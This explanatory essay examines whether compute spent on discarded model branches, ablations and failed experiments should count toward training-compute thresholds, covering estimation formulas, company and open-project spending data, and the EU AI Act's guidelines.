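# Whether compute spent on discarded model branches should count toward a model's training compute

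## What training compute is and why laws count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some laws use it to identify the most powerful models. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train (a one with 25 zeros) has to notify the regulator, test the model for serious risks and protect it from theft. But developers rarely train a model just once. A company may train five versions, abandon four and release the fifth, but must report a single number. People who write and study these rules disagree about whether that number should include the operations used to train the four abandoned versions.

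### What happens in training

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A computer converts text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, and produces a guess at the next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. During training, the computer compares its guesses with the actual next tokens and adjusts the weights slightly to make the guesses better. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

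Most of the computation happens in pre-training, when the model trains on a huge and varied body of text. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Throughout, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as backups. The developer can also continue training from a checkpoint in two different ways, compare the results and drop the worse one. The dropped line of training is a discarded branch, and its weights do not go into the released model. The final run is the training whose updates produced the released weights.

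Researchers disagree about where the final run ends. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an early defence of regulating by compute, recommended counting only pre-training. They noted that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute, and that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a regulator would have to keep re-measuring it. The first reason is now weaker. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, estimated that the later stages made up about 20% of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Their study for the European Commission's research service, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, proposed counting everything that directly updates the final weights.

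### Two ways to estimate it

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers held by a computer. It is the total number of these operations, regardless of how fast the computer performs them. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 article from the Institute for Law & AI, compare it to the distance a car has travelled rather than the car's speed. In practice, developers estimate the total. The European Commission (2025) gives two methods in the annex to its guidelines, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware.

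The architecture method rests on a simple piece of bookkeeping. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards, to find out how each weight should change, takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A small model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, therefore needs 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This is just under 10^23 FLOP, the threshold that the European Commission uses as part of its test for whether a model is "general-purpose". A developer who trained two such models and discarded one would have used 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in total, so the remaining model would exceed the threshold only if the discarded model's compute counted.

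The formula is an approximation. For a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. Very long texts take more compute than the formula estimates. The error is still small. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

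The hardware method starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At 40% utilisation that falls to about 7.5 × 10^19, so training the small model above would take a thousand A100s one week.

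The two methods give similar results when developers have published enough to try both. Erben and colleagues compared 23 such pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which matters little when the thresholds in use are a factor of ten apart. But the methods count different things. The formula requires someone to specify the model and the tokens. A hardware total includes everything that ran on the chips during the period, including failed attempts, and nobody can sort the operations by purpose afterwards unless the developer kept the jobs on separate machines.

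Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to calculate because the model has to generate text before it can learn from it. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses a formula that counts two operations per parameter for every token the model generates, including those in rejected answers, and six for every token it then trains on. If the model generates ten tokens for each one the developer keeps, roughly 70% of the operations go into discarded text. So even a final run can include a lot of discarded work, which this formula counts.

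According to Pistillo and colleagues, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and estimates usually cover only the last pre-training run. They leave out earlier tests largely because outsiders lack data on them. Epoch AI, the research group whose database supplies many published figures, says that developers seldom report how much compute they used on earlier attempts. Its guide to estimating compute advises against counting these "tweak runs", though it grants that they are important.

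### Why regulators chose compute

Training compute is one of the few things a regulator can use to identify powerful models early. Test scores exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. A developer can work out compute before training, and has good reason to, since a large run uses tens of thousands of chips for months. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training starts that a model will cross a threshold. Outsiders can also check the figure, at least roughly, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without looking at the customer's code or data.

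Compute also tracks the cost of training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, assuming a price they called rather optimistic. A threshold that high does not affect universities and small firms.

Measuring compute is useful because compute affects what models can do. The early evidence for this came from scaling laws. Researchers trained many models of different sizes and found that loss, a score for how wrong a model's predictions are, fell smoothly as compute, data and parameters grew. Developers now rely on this pattern to plan. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they can estimate how much a larger run will improve a model before they pay for it.

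Loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do, though, and its abilities don't settle how dangerous it is. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The harm a capable model does also depends on who has access to it and how well others can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler link compute to loss, loss to capability and capability to risk, but say each link is imperfect. They conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

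### How strong the link is now

The best recent measurement comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026). In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, they compared compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times the compute was associated with about 2.2 times the odds of a correct answer, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to nearly 70%. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but that figure is based on the best model at the start of the period and the best at the end, so it applies mainly to the very top models. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently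 as those at the 10th.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from thousands of models to estimate how good a model can become after fine-tuning and other post-training, given its pre-training compute. The paper then tests this estimated ceiling on later models. The ceiling held steady on four of six benchmarks but kept rising on hard mathematics, where the same pre-training compute allowed more ability each year. Using compute to predict the ceiling for later models helped less than one might expect, with an average error of 2.2% across the six benchmarks, against 3.6% for a method that ignored compute.

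I would not read either result as support for leaving discarded branches out, or for putting them in.

Both studies measure only pre-training compute because outsiders can estimate it. Nobody has published the data needed to test whether including abandoned work would make compute a better or worse predictor of ability. However, Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation as a likely cause of the large differences that compute does not explain.

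The link between compute and ability also changes over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP would take under 3 × 10^23 two years later. The estimate is very uncertain, since the same analysis gives anything from no reduction to a fiftyfold one, depending on which models it includes. Progress also seems to depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a gain of perhaps 20-fold for models trained with only 10^16 FLOP.

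A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date as models below it become more capable and growing budgets push more models above it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and that the biggest runs now likely exceed 10^26 FLOP. Developers can also shift compute from training to use. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if it reasons at greater length or tries each problem many times, and that existing thresholds don't account for this.

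For these reasons, even defenders of compute thresholds give them a limited role. Heim and Koessler call them an "initial filter", and Pistillo and colleagues a "filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". A model that crosses the threshold should be examined more closely, and the test results should determine which safeguards it needs. EU law already treats online platforms this way. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose, whether or not they have caused harm. A model trained with little compute can still be dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues cite MegaSyn, a specialised drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to search for poisons. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons.

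### Two purposes in one number

Erben and colleagues list "capability-tracking" and "cost-tracking" as separate advantages of compute, and they also serve separate purposes. A compute threshold can be a proxy for what a model can do, or a filter that picks out well-resourced developers and exempts the rest. Regulators have rarely had to choose between these purposes, because the companies that train the largest models also tend to have the most money. California's legislature did separate the two tests in a 2024 bill, later vetoed by the governor, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing also cost more than $100 million.

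Whether discarded branches count can determine which developers have to report. Suppose an established laboratory uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments and abandoned versions, then 9 × 10^24 on its final run. A newcomer follows a published recipe and uses 1.1 × 10^25 on a single run that works. If the threshold is 10^25 and only the final run counts, the newcomer has to report and the laboratory does not, although the laboratory used more than four times as much compute in total.

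That rule has failed as a filter for resources. Heim and Koessler's dollar figures have the same gap, since they leave out staff and all computing beyond pre-training. The rule may still have worked as a proxy for capability if the laboratory's experiments did not improve the model it released. If they did, 9 × 10^24 is too low a figure for that model, though 4.9 × 10^25 is not necessarily the right one.

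## What developers discard, and how much computing it takes

The laboratory in that example used about 80% of its compute outside the final run, which is realistic for a large AI company. Three real companies spent an estimated 77% to 90% of their research computing budgets outside the final runs of released models. Smaller open projects that publish their accounts report lower shares, from about a third to a little under two thirds. None of these figures is measured in operations, the unit the laws use, and the company figures include some work that developers did not discard.

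### Kinds of discarded work

Before a large run, developers train many small models and extrapolate from their results to predict how the large one will perform. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained test models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, then used the results to choose the size of its 405-billion-parameter flagship and the amount of text to train it on. The flagship took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so even a hundred tests at the top of that range would have added less than 3%. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute.

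Ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one ingredient of a training recipe to measure its effect, can take much more compute. For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tested whether a model learns better if it also has to predict the token after next. It trained a mid-sized model, with about 21 billion active parameters, on 540 billion tokens with the extra prediction and again without it, and ran the same comparison at a smaller size. By the six-operations formula, each mid-sized version took around 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of what DeepSeek-V3 itself needed. The two versions together took 4%, so 25 such comparisons would use as much compute as the final run.

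Some discarded work happens during the final run. If training becomes unstable and the loss suddenly jumps, developers often go back to an earlier checkpoint. Google's researchers reported about 20 such jumps while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, in 2022. Each time, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. The run had about 255,000 steps, so rewinding to before the jumps discarded less than 1% of the run's work, plus whatever the chips did between each jump and the restart. Hardware failures also discard work, because a crash wipes out everything done since the last checkpoint. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 flagship, but still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

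A bug can waste far more computing than a rewind does. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, had trained its small model SmolLM3 on about a trillion tokens when the team noticed that it was scoring worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The software had mistakenly used the same random numbers to set the starting weights on chips that held different parts of the model. The team fixed the bug and started over, discarding about a tenth as much training as the final run took.

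Developers also train several versions of one model and keep the best. Even the random seed, an arbitrary number that affects details such as the order of the training examples, can change how well a fine-tuned model scores. For *Tülu 3* (2024), a fully documented fine-tuning recipe, Lambert and colleagues at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) ran the same fine-tuning with several seeds and also tried averaging the weights of the resulting models. Averaging did not reliably beat the best single run, so they kept that run and dropped the others. Fine-tuning uses little compute, so the dropped runs wasted far less than versions that diverge early in pre-training would.

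The largest single losses are big models that are never released. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters that it was still training. Meta postponed the release, and only two smaller models in the family, Scout and Maverick, came out that spring. Meta had said the family's training set contained more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth was trained on 30 trillion tokens, it took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold. Some of that compute still contributed to a released model, because Meta used Behemoth's outputs to help train Maverick.

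Synthetic data, or model-generated training data, can fail too. The Llama 3 team had its flagship model write programming examples and then trained the model on them. This didn't help, and sometimes made the model worse. The team got better results after it started running the generated code and using the errors as feedback. A failed attempt uses compute both to generate the data and to train on it.

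### An estimate for three companies

These examples show what developers discard, but not how much it adds up to across a company, which companies seldom disclose. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their computing spending on research and development (R&D) when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those totals with the estimated cost of the final runs behind each company's released models. It also includes an earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which, according to Epoch AI, relies on media reports.

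Final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI (roughly $480 million of about $5 billion), 22.6% at MiniMax (roughly $32 million of $141 million) and 12.3% at Z.ai (roughly $27 million of $216 million).

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the companies' filings, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They took the number of operations behind each model, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it into money:

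cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The chips in question, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, have a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Nobody outside the companies knows the true utilisation or price. Denain and Wu assumed that pre-training utilisation was usually between 15% and 35%, and that a chip-hour usually cost between $1.50 and $3. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from around those ranges to see how much the result varied. Each repetition used the same price and utilisation for every model. This is sensible because if one company's chips were cheap in a given year, they were probably cheap for all its models, so the errors would not cancel out.

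Even so, the results are rough. The biggest uncertainty is Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is too low, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts Hailuo's experiments. Utilisation during reinforcement learning is also uncertain. The study's main text assumes 5% to 20%, while its appendix gives 1% to 10%, and halving utilisation doubles the estimated cost.

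The operation counts are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, treats a "confident" figure as accurate only to within a factor of three, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 31. Denain and Wu varied the operation counts only for models that lacked enough published information, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than their simulation shows.

Companies pay for experiments before they release a model, so the study matches each year of spending with models released one quarter later. For example, it matches MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models MiniMax released in 2025. If the real delay is longer, the study compares final runs with too late a budget, and because budgets are growing fast, the final runs' share would look too small. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, so each extra quarter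 of delay would raise the final runs' share of it by about 30%. The first extra quarter would raise that share from 9.6% to 12.6%.

For Z.ai, by contrast, the estimate probably overstates the final runs' share, because the company's R&D figure covers only what it paid outside firms for computing and leaves out the cost of running its own machines.

None of these problems seems large enough to overturn the main finding. Denain and Wu would have to be wrong by a factor of five for final runs to take half of OpenAI's R&D budget. The finding is weaker for MiniMax, where an error of a little over a factor of two would be enough.

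### From money to operations

Denain and Wu call it an important caveat that the study measures spending, while a threshold is set in operations. Engineers work hard to keep every chip busy in a final run, but during experiments chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs, restart failed jobs or decide what to try next. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on the final run, so the final run's share of operations should be higher than its share of spending.

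The study does not say how much higher, but it is easy to work out for any given gap. Let s be the final runs' share of spending, and let f be how many times more operations a dollar buys in a final run than elsewhere:

final runs' share of operations = (s × f) ÷ (s × f + 1 − s)

The last two columns below use this formula with two illustrative values of f.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share of spending | Share of operations if f = 2 | Share of operations if f = 4 |
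|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | 18% | 30% |
| MiniMax, Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 37% | 54% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 22% | 36% |

At OpenAI, final runs would account for half of all operations only if a dollar spent on them bought more than nine times as many operations as a dollar spent on other work. That seems unlikely, since final runs now include a lot of reinforcement learning, which also uses chips inefficiently. At MiniMax, a ratio of about three and a half would be enough, so final runs there may have used about half of all operations.

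The compute used outside the final runs was also not all discarded, since it includes basic research, tests for unreleased models, and the generation of synthetic data, some of which goes straight into the final run. The study's figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on discarded work than a measurement of it. The figure can't be applied to a single model, because a company that spends nine times as much on other R&D as on its final runs over a year may have a far lower ratio for one model and a far higher one for another.

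### What Anthropic has disclosed

Denain and Wu hoped that share offerings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide better data. Anthropic's October 2026 filing shows that it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. R&D therefore took more than $4.4 billion in six months, but an R&D total doesn't separate final training runs from other R&D work.

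Another disclosure allows a rough guess at the split. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on how the company's models had improved, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Citing that publication, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that the strongest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

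Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about prices and utilisation in pre-training, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $120 million to $560 million, or 3% to 13% of the $4.4 billion Anthropic spent on R&D in six months. These percentages aren't reliable, because Anthropic released several models in 2026, uses different chips and pays its own prices. But even at $560 million each, it would take at least eight runs of that size to use up the six months of R&D spending. The figures are consistent with the pattern at the other three companies but don't confirm it.

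Anthropic has also begun to publish how it divides its research computing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes such figures as a way for outsiders to follow AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the company's R&D compute and research led by AI took about 12%. These figures show that a company can sort its computing by purpose, but they don't separate final runs from experiments, since either category could include both.

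No newer estimate has replaced the one for OpenAI. In September 2026, when Epoch AI published data on who uses the world's AI chips, it still referred to its 2024 figure. Compute budgets have grown a lot since then. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. There is no particular reason to assume that the split stayed the same as budgets grew, though it could have.

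### Open projects that published their accounts

A few open projects have reported their development work directly, so nobody has to infer it from company budgets. The clearest account is Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the team built SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. It records the work in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour).

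| Work on SmolLM3 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 276,480 |
| Ablations for pre-training | 69,120 |
| Ablations for a later stage, with more selective data | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 |
| Total | 437,760 |

Ablations, the restart and debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours, 58% as much as the main run and 37% of the total. The failed start described earlier accounts for much of the restart and debugging time. Because the chips were all of the same type, GPU-hours are a closer measure of operations than dollars are, but they still include time when a chip was waiting.

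*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison et al., 2025) uses electricity use to estimate the carbon emissions from building a series of models at Ai2 with up to 13 billion active parameters, including several from the OLMo family. Development work, such as failed runs and the search for good settings, produced about half as much carbon as the final training, or about a third of the total, which is close to Hugging Face's result.

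An older project spent more of its effort on experiments. A large international collaboration released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, in 2022, when much less was publicly known about training at that scale. The team changed the number format for the final run because its earlier attempt at a 104-billion-parameter model had repeatedly become unstable and failed to recover. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM*, Luccioni and colleagues (2022) found that the final run caused a little over a third of the emissions from the electricity used for the project's computing, and that other experiments and models caused the rest.

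The open projects discarded a smaller share than the companies seem to have, partly because their accounts cover different work. Hugging Face's table covers one model and leaves out the work on earlier models. A company's R&D total covers every project, including those that will not produce anything for years. Open teams also have small budgets, which limit their experiments, and they need fewer experiments because they can start from published recipes.

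In these accounts, total compute ranges from about 1.5 to about 10 times the compute of the final run, and almost every account uses different units. A regulator who knew only the size of a final run could not work out the rest with a standard multiplier.

### The DeepSeek-V3 figure

In January 2025 many news reports confused the cost of a final training run with the cost of a whole project. They said that DeepSeek had built a leading model for under $6 million, and compared this with the billions that American companies were spending. The figure came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which states clearly that the figure covers only the final training run.

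DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, 119,000 to teach the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the run would have cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek had its own cluster of 2,048 chips, and this figure doesn't measure what it paid for them.

The report adds that the sum leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". It gives no total for that work. The final run seems to have gone unusually smoothly, with no rewinding to an earlier checkpoint, so almost everything DeepSeek discarded would fall outside the $5.576 million. The comparison with American companies was misleading because it set the cost of one final run against budgets that also covered experiments, staff and data centres. A fairer comparison would have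 been with the roughly $480 million OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024, although DeepSeek's run would still have looked remarkably cheap.

The omission could also matter for regulation. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold of 10^25. The whole project would have crossed the threshold if DeepSeek had used about twice as many operations on other work as on the final run. If a dollar buys twice as many operations in a final run as elsewhere, other work took about 4.7 times as many operations as final runs at OpenAI, 3.6 times as many at Z.ai and 1.7 times as many at MiniMax.

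## What existing laws and official guidance count

The EU, California and New York do not count all the compute spent on a model's development. Even if DeepSeek used twice as much compute on experiments as on DeepSeek-V3's final run, the model would still be at about a third of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations on the European Commission's reading, because the Commission excludes experiments that only gave researchers information. The California and New York laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations and do not mention abandoned work, which most naturally means that it does not count there either. The EU rule does count some discarded compute, and its wording is more open to argument than it first appears.

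### The EU Act and its recital

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models, if the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations. The model is then classed as having "systemic risk", and the Act's extra duties apply. The article does not define "cumulative".

The EU AI Act describes what counts toward a model's training compute in one of its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The official text, the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, includes computation used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. It lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning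 as examples, so other activities may count too.

Intention is an awkward test for discarded branches because a developer usually starts a branch hoping it will become the better model, and learns only later that it has failed. Read literally, the recital could cover all the compute spent on that branch. A developer would answer that the compute has to enhance "the model", meaning the one on the market, and that the abandoned version was a different model. The recital's stated reason for counting compute, that it approximates what a model can do, also supports this reading, but the recital doesn't settle the question.

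### What the Commission counts

In the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the European Commission says that developers should generally count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and in particular any compute that directly contributed to updating the model's weights. This test is based on results, unlike the recital's, which is based on intentions.

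This way of counting applies to the 10^25 threshold. For the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. The 3.8-billion-parameter model described earlier therefore stays below 10^23 even if its developer trained and discarded a second one.

At the higher threshold, developers must count the operations used to generate any private synthetic data they train on, including data they rejected. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts all 100, because it needed all 100 to find those 10. But if the whole experiment fails and the developer discards its results, it doesn't have to count any of the compute used. Meta's failed first attempt to generate synthetic programming data for Llama 3 would probably be exempt, while the later attempt that worked would count, including the answers Meta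 filtered out.

A developer that averages the weights of several versions, or starts training from existing weights, must also add the compute that produced all of those weights. The Commission sets no minimum share, so the compute for a version that makes up 5% of an average counts in full. If Ai2's averaged version of Tülu 3 had beaten the best single run, the EU rule would have counted the compute from every run in the average.

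The Commission also lists examples of compute that developers need not count, and says the list may change as technology evolves:

| Compute a developer may leave out | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | A free, downloadable collection of model-written exercises |
| Purely diagnostic work | Benchmark tests, or attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Work that helps only through what people learned from it | Exploratory research into more efficient training, failed synthetic-data experiments |
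| Training the parent model used in distillation | Training the teacher on whose outputs the student learns |
| Training auxiliary models | A reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Repeating part of a calculation instead of storing its result |

This list does not name discarded branches. They fit best under the exemption for compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", as when a team trains a branch, sees that it is worse, and does something else. The exemption does not apply if the branch contributes in any other way. For example, outputs from Meta's unreleased Behemoth helped to train Maverick. Behemoth's own training would not count toward Maverick, because developers may leave out the training of a parent model. The much smaller amount of compute that produced the outputs probably would count, as synthetic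 data generation.

The word "humans" may become a problem sooner, because AI already leads part of the research at Anthropic. If an AI agent runs a hundred ablations, picks the best settings and starts the next run with them, no human has learned anything, so the exemption, read literally, would not cover those ablations. The guidelines do not address this case, and the Commission probably did not have it in mind.

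### From the draft to the final rule

In its April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the European Commission's AI Office initially proposed to count activities that were part of the training or fed directly into it. It would have excluded everything before the large pre-training run, such as research, prototypes, small test runs and the search for good settings.

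A cut-off date is easy to apply, but it doesn't settle whether to count a branch that splits off halfway through pre-training and is then discarded. The developer trained the branch after the cut-off, yet it may not have been part of the training of the released model. The final rule handles this case better, since the branch's compute contributed only lessons to the released model. The final rule is less clear about an automated search for good settings before the run. The draft would have excluded that search, but under the final text, whether it counts may depend on whether a person or a program drew the conclusions.

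### Arguments for counting a branch anyway

A lawyer could still argue from the guidelines themselves that an abandoned branch counts. Outside the annex, the Commission defines a "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and whatever its developer does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. If a team fine-tunes one pre-trained base in two different ways, both branches belong to one model, even after the team drops one of them. The annex requires developers to count compute that directly contributes to updating the weights of "the model", which under this broad definition would include compute spent on the dropped branch.

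The Commission probably did not mean this. It gives weight updates as a clear example of compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and discarded updates do not contribute directly. It adopted the broad definition so that safety duties would apply to every later version of a model. The argument also fails for a branch with its own pre-training run, because the same definition would make that branch a separate model. Still, a court might take up the conflict, since the Commission does not discuss it.

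Under the Commission's rule, rejected samples count toward training compute because they were needed to find good ones. A developer that trains five versions of a model to find one good one has carried out the same kind of search. The Commission did not extend its rule to discarded versions, though it is hard to see a difference in principle. Counting versions could add far more compute than counting samples, because the four failed versions may have taken as much compute as everything else together.

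### How firm the EU rule is

The guidelines do not bind developers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and officials will have to judge each case on its facts. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that departs from them would have to rely on the court agreeing with its reading. Enforcement has included fines since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million.

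The counting rule does not seem to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, gives the guidelines two 2026 dates, 28 April and 18 July, apparently by mistake. The content it describes matches the text the Commission published on 18 July 2025, and in May 2026 the Commission's download page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only that version. Lawmakers did amend the AI Act itself in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, describes the amendment as a response to problems such as missing technical standards, which had delayed the rules for high-risk systems.

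There has been more pressure to change the threshold than the counting rule. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, and that it had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The Commission can change it without a new law. While the threshold stays at 10^25, the counting rule matters less and less to the largest developers, whose final runs exceed it anyway, and more to developers whose final runs fall just below it.

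### One project, three totals

A hypothetical project shows how much the total depends on the counting rule. A developer uses 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP on its final run and 1.5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data for that run, keeping one sample in ten. It also uses 2.5 × 10^24 on a branch that it later drops, counting only the compute used after the branch split from an early checkpoint. Ablations use 1.0 × 10^24, and a failed synthetic-data experiment uses 0.5 × 10^24. The table gives amounts in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears as 10.

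| Work | Final-run count | Commission's rule | Whole-project count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Synthetic data, including rejected samples | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Abandoned branch | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Ablations | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Failed data experiment | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 7.0 | 8.5 | 12.5 |

Only the whole-project count crosses the threshold. The Commission's figure of 8.5 includes 1.35 for samples that the developer discarded, so even this rule counts some wasted compute. If the synthetic data were public, the figure would fall to 7.0.

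If, shortly before release, the team averages the abandoned branch's weights with those of the main line and finds that the mixture works better, the branch's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP counts. The Commission's figure then rises from 8.5 × 10^24 to 11.0 × 10^24, which is over the 10^25 threshold, and the developer has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. This happens even though averaging takes almost no compute and involves no new training.

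Developers are supposed to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run begins, when they cannot yet know which branches will fail or later be merged. The Commission therefore expects developers whose first estimate is below the threshold to keep tracking their compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

### The permitted error

Developers may use any estimation method as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions. The April draft was stricter about approximations, presuming them valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%.

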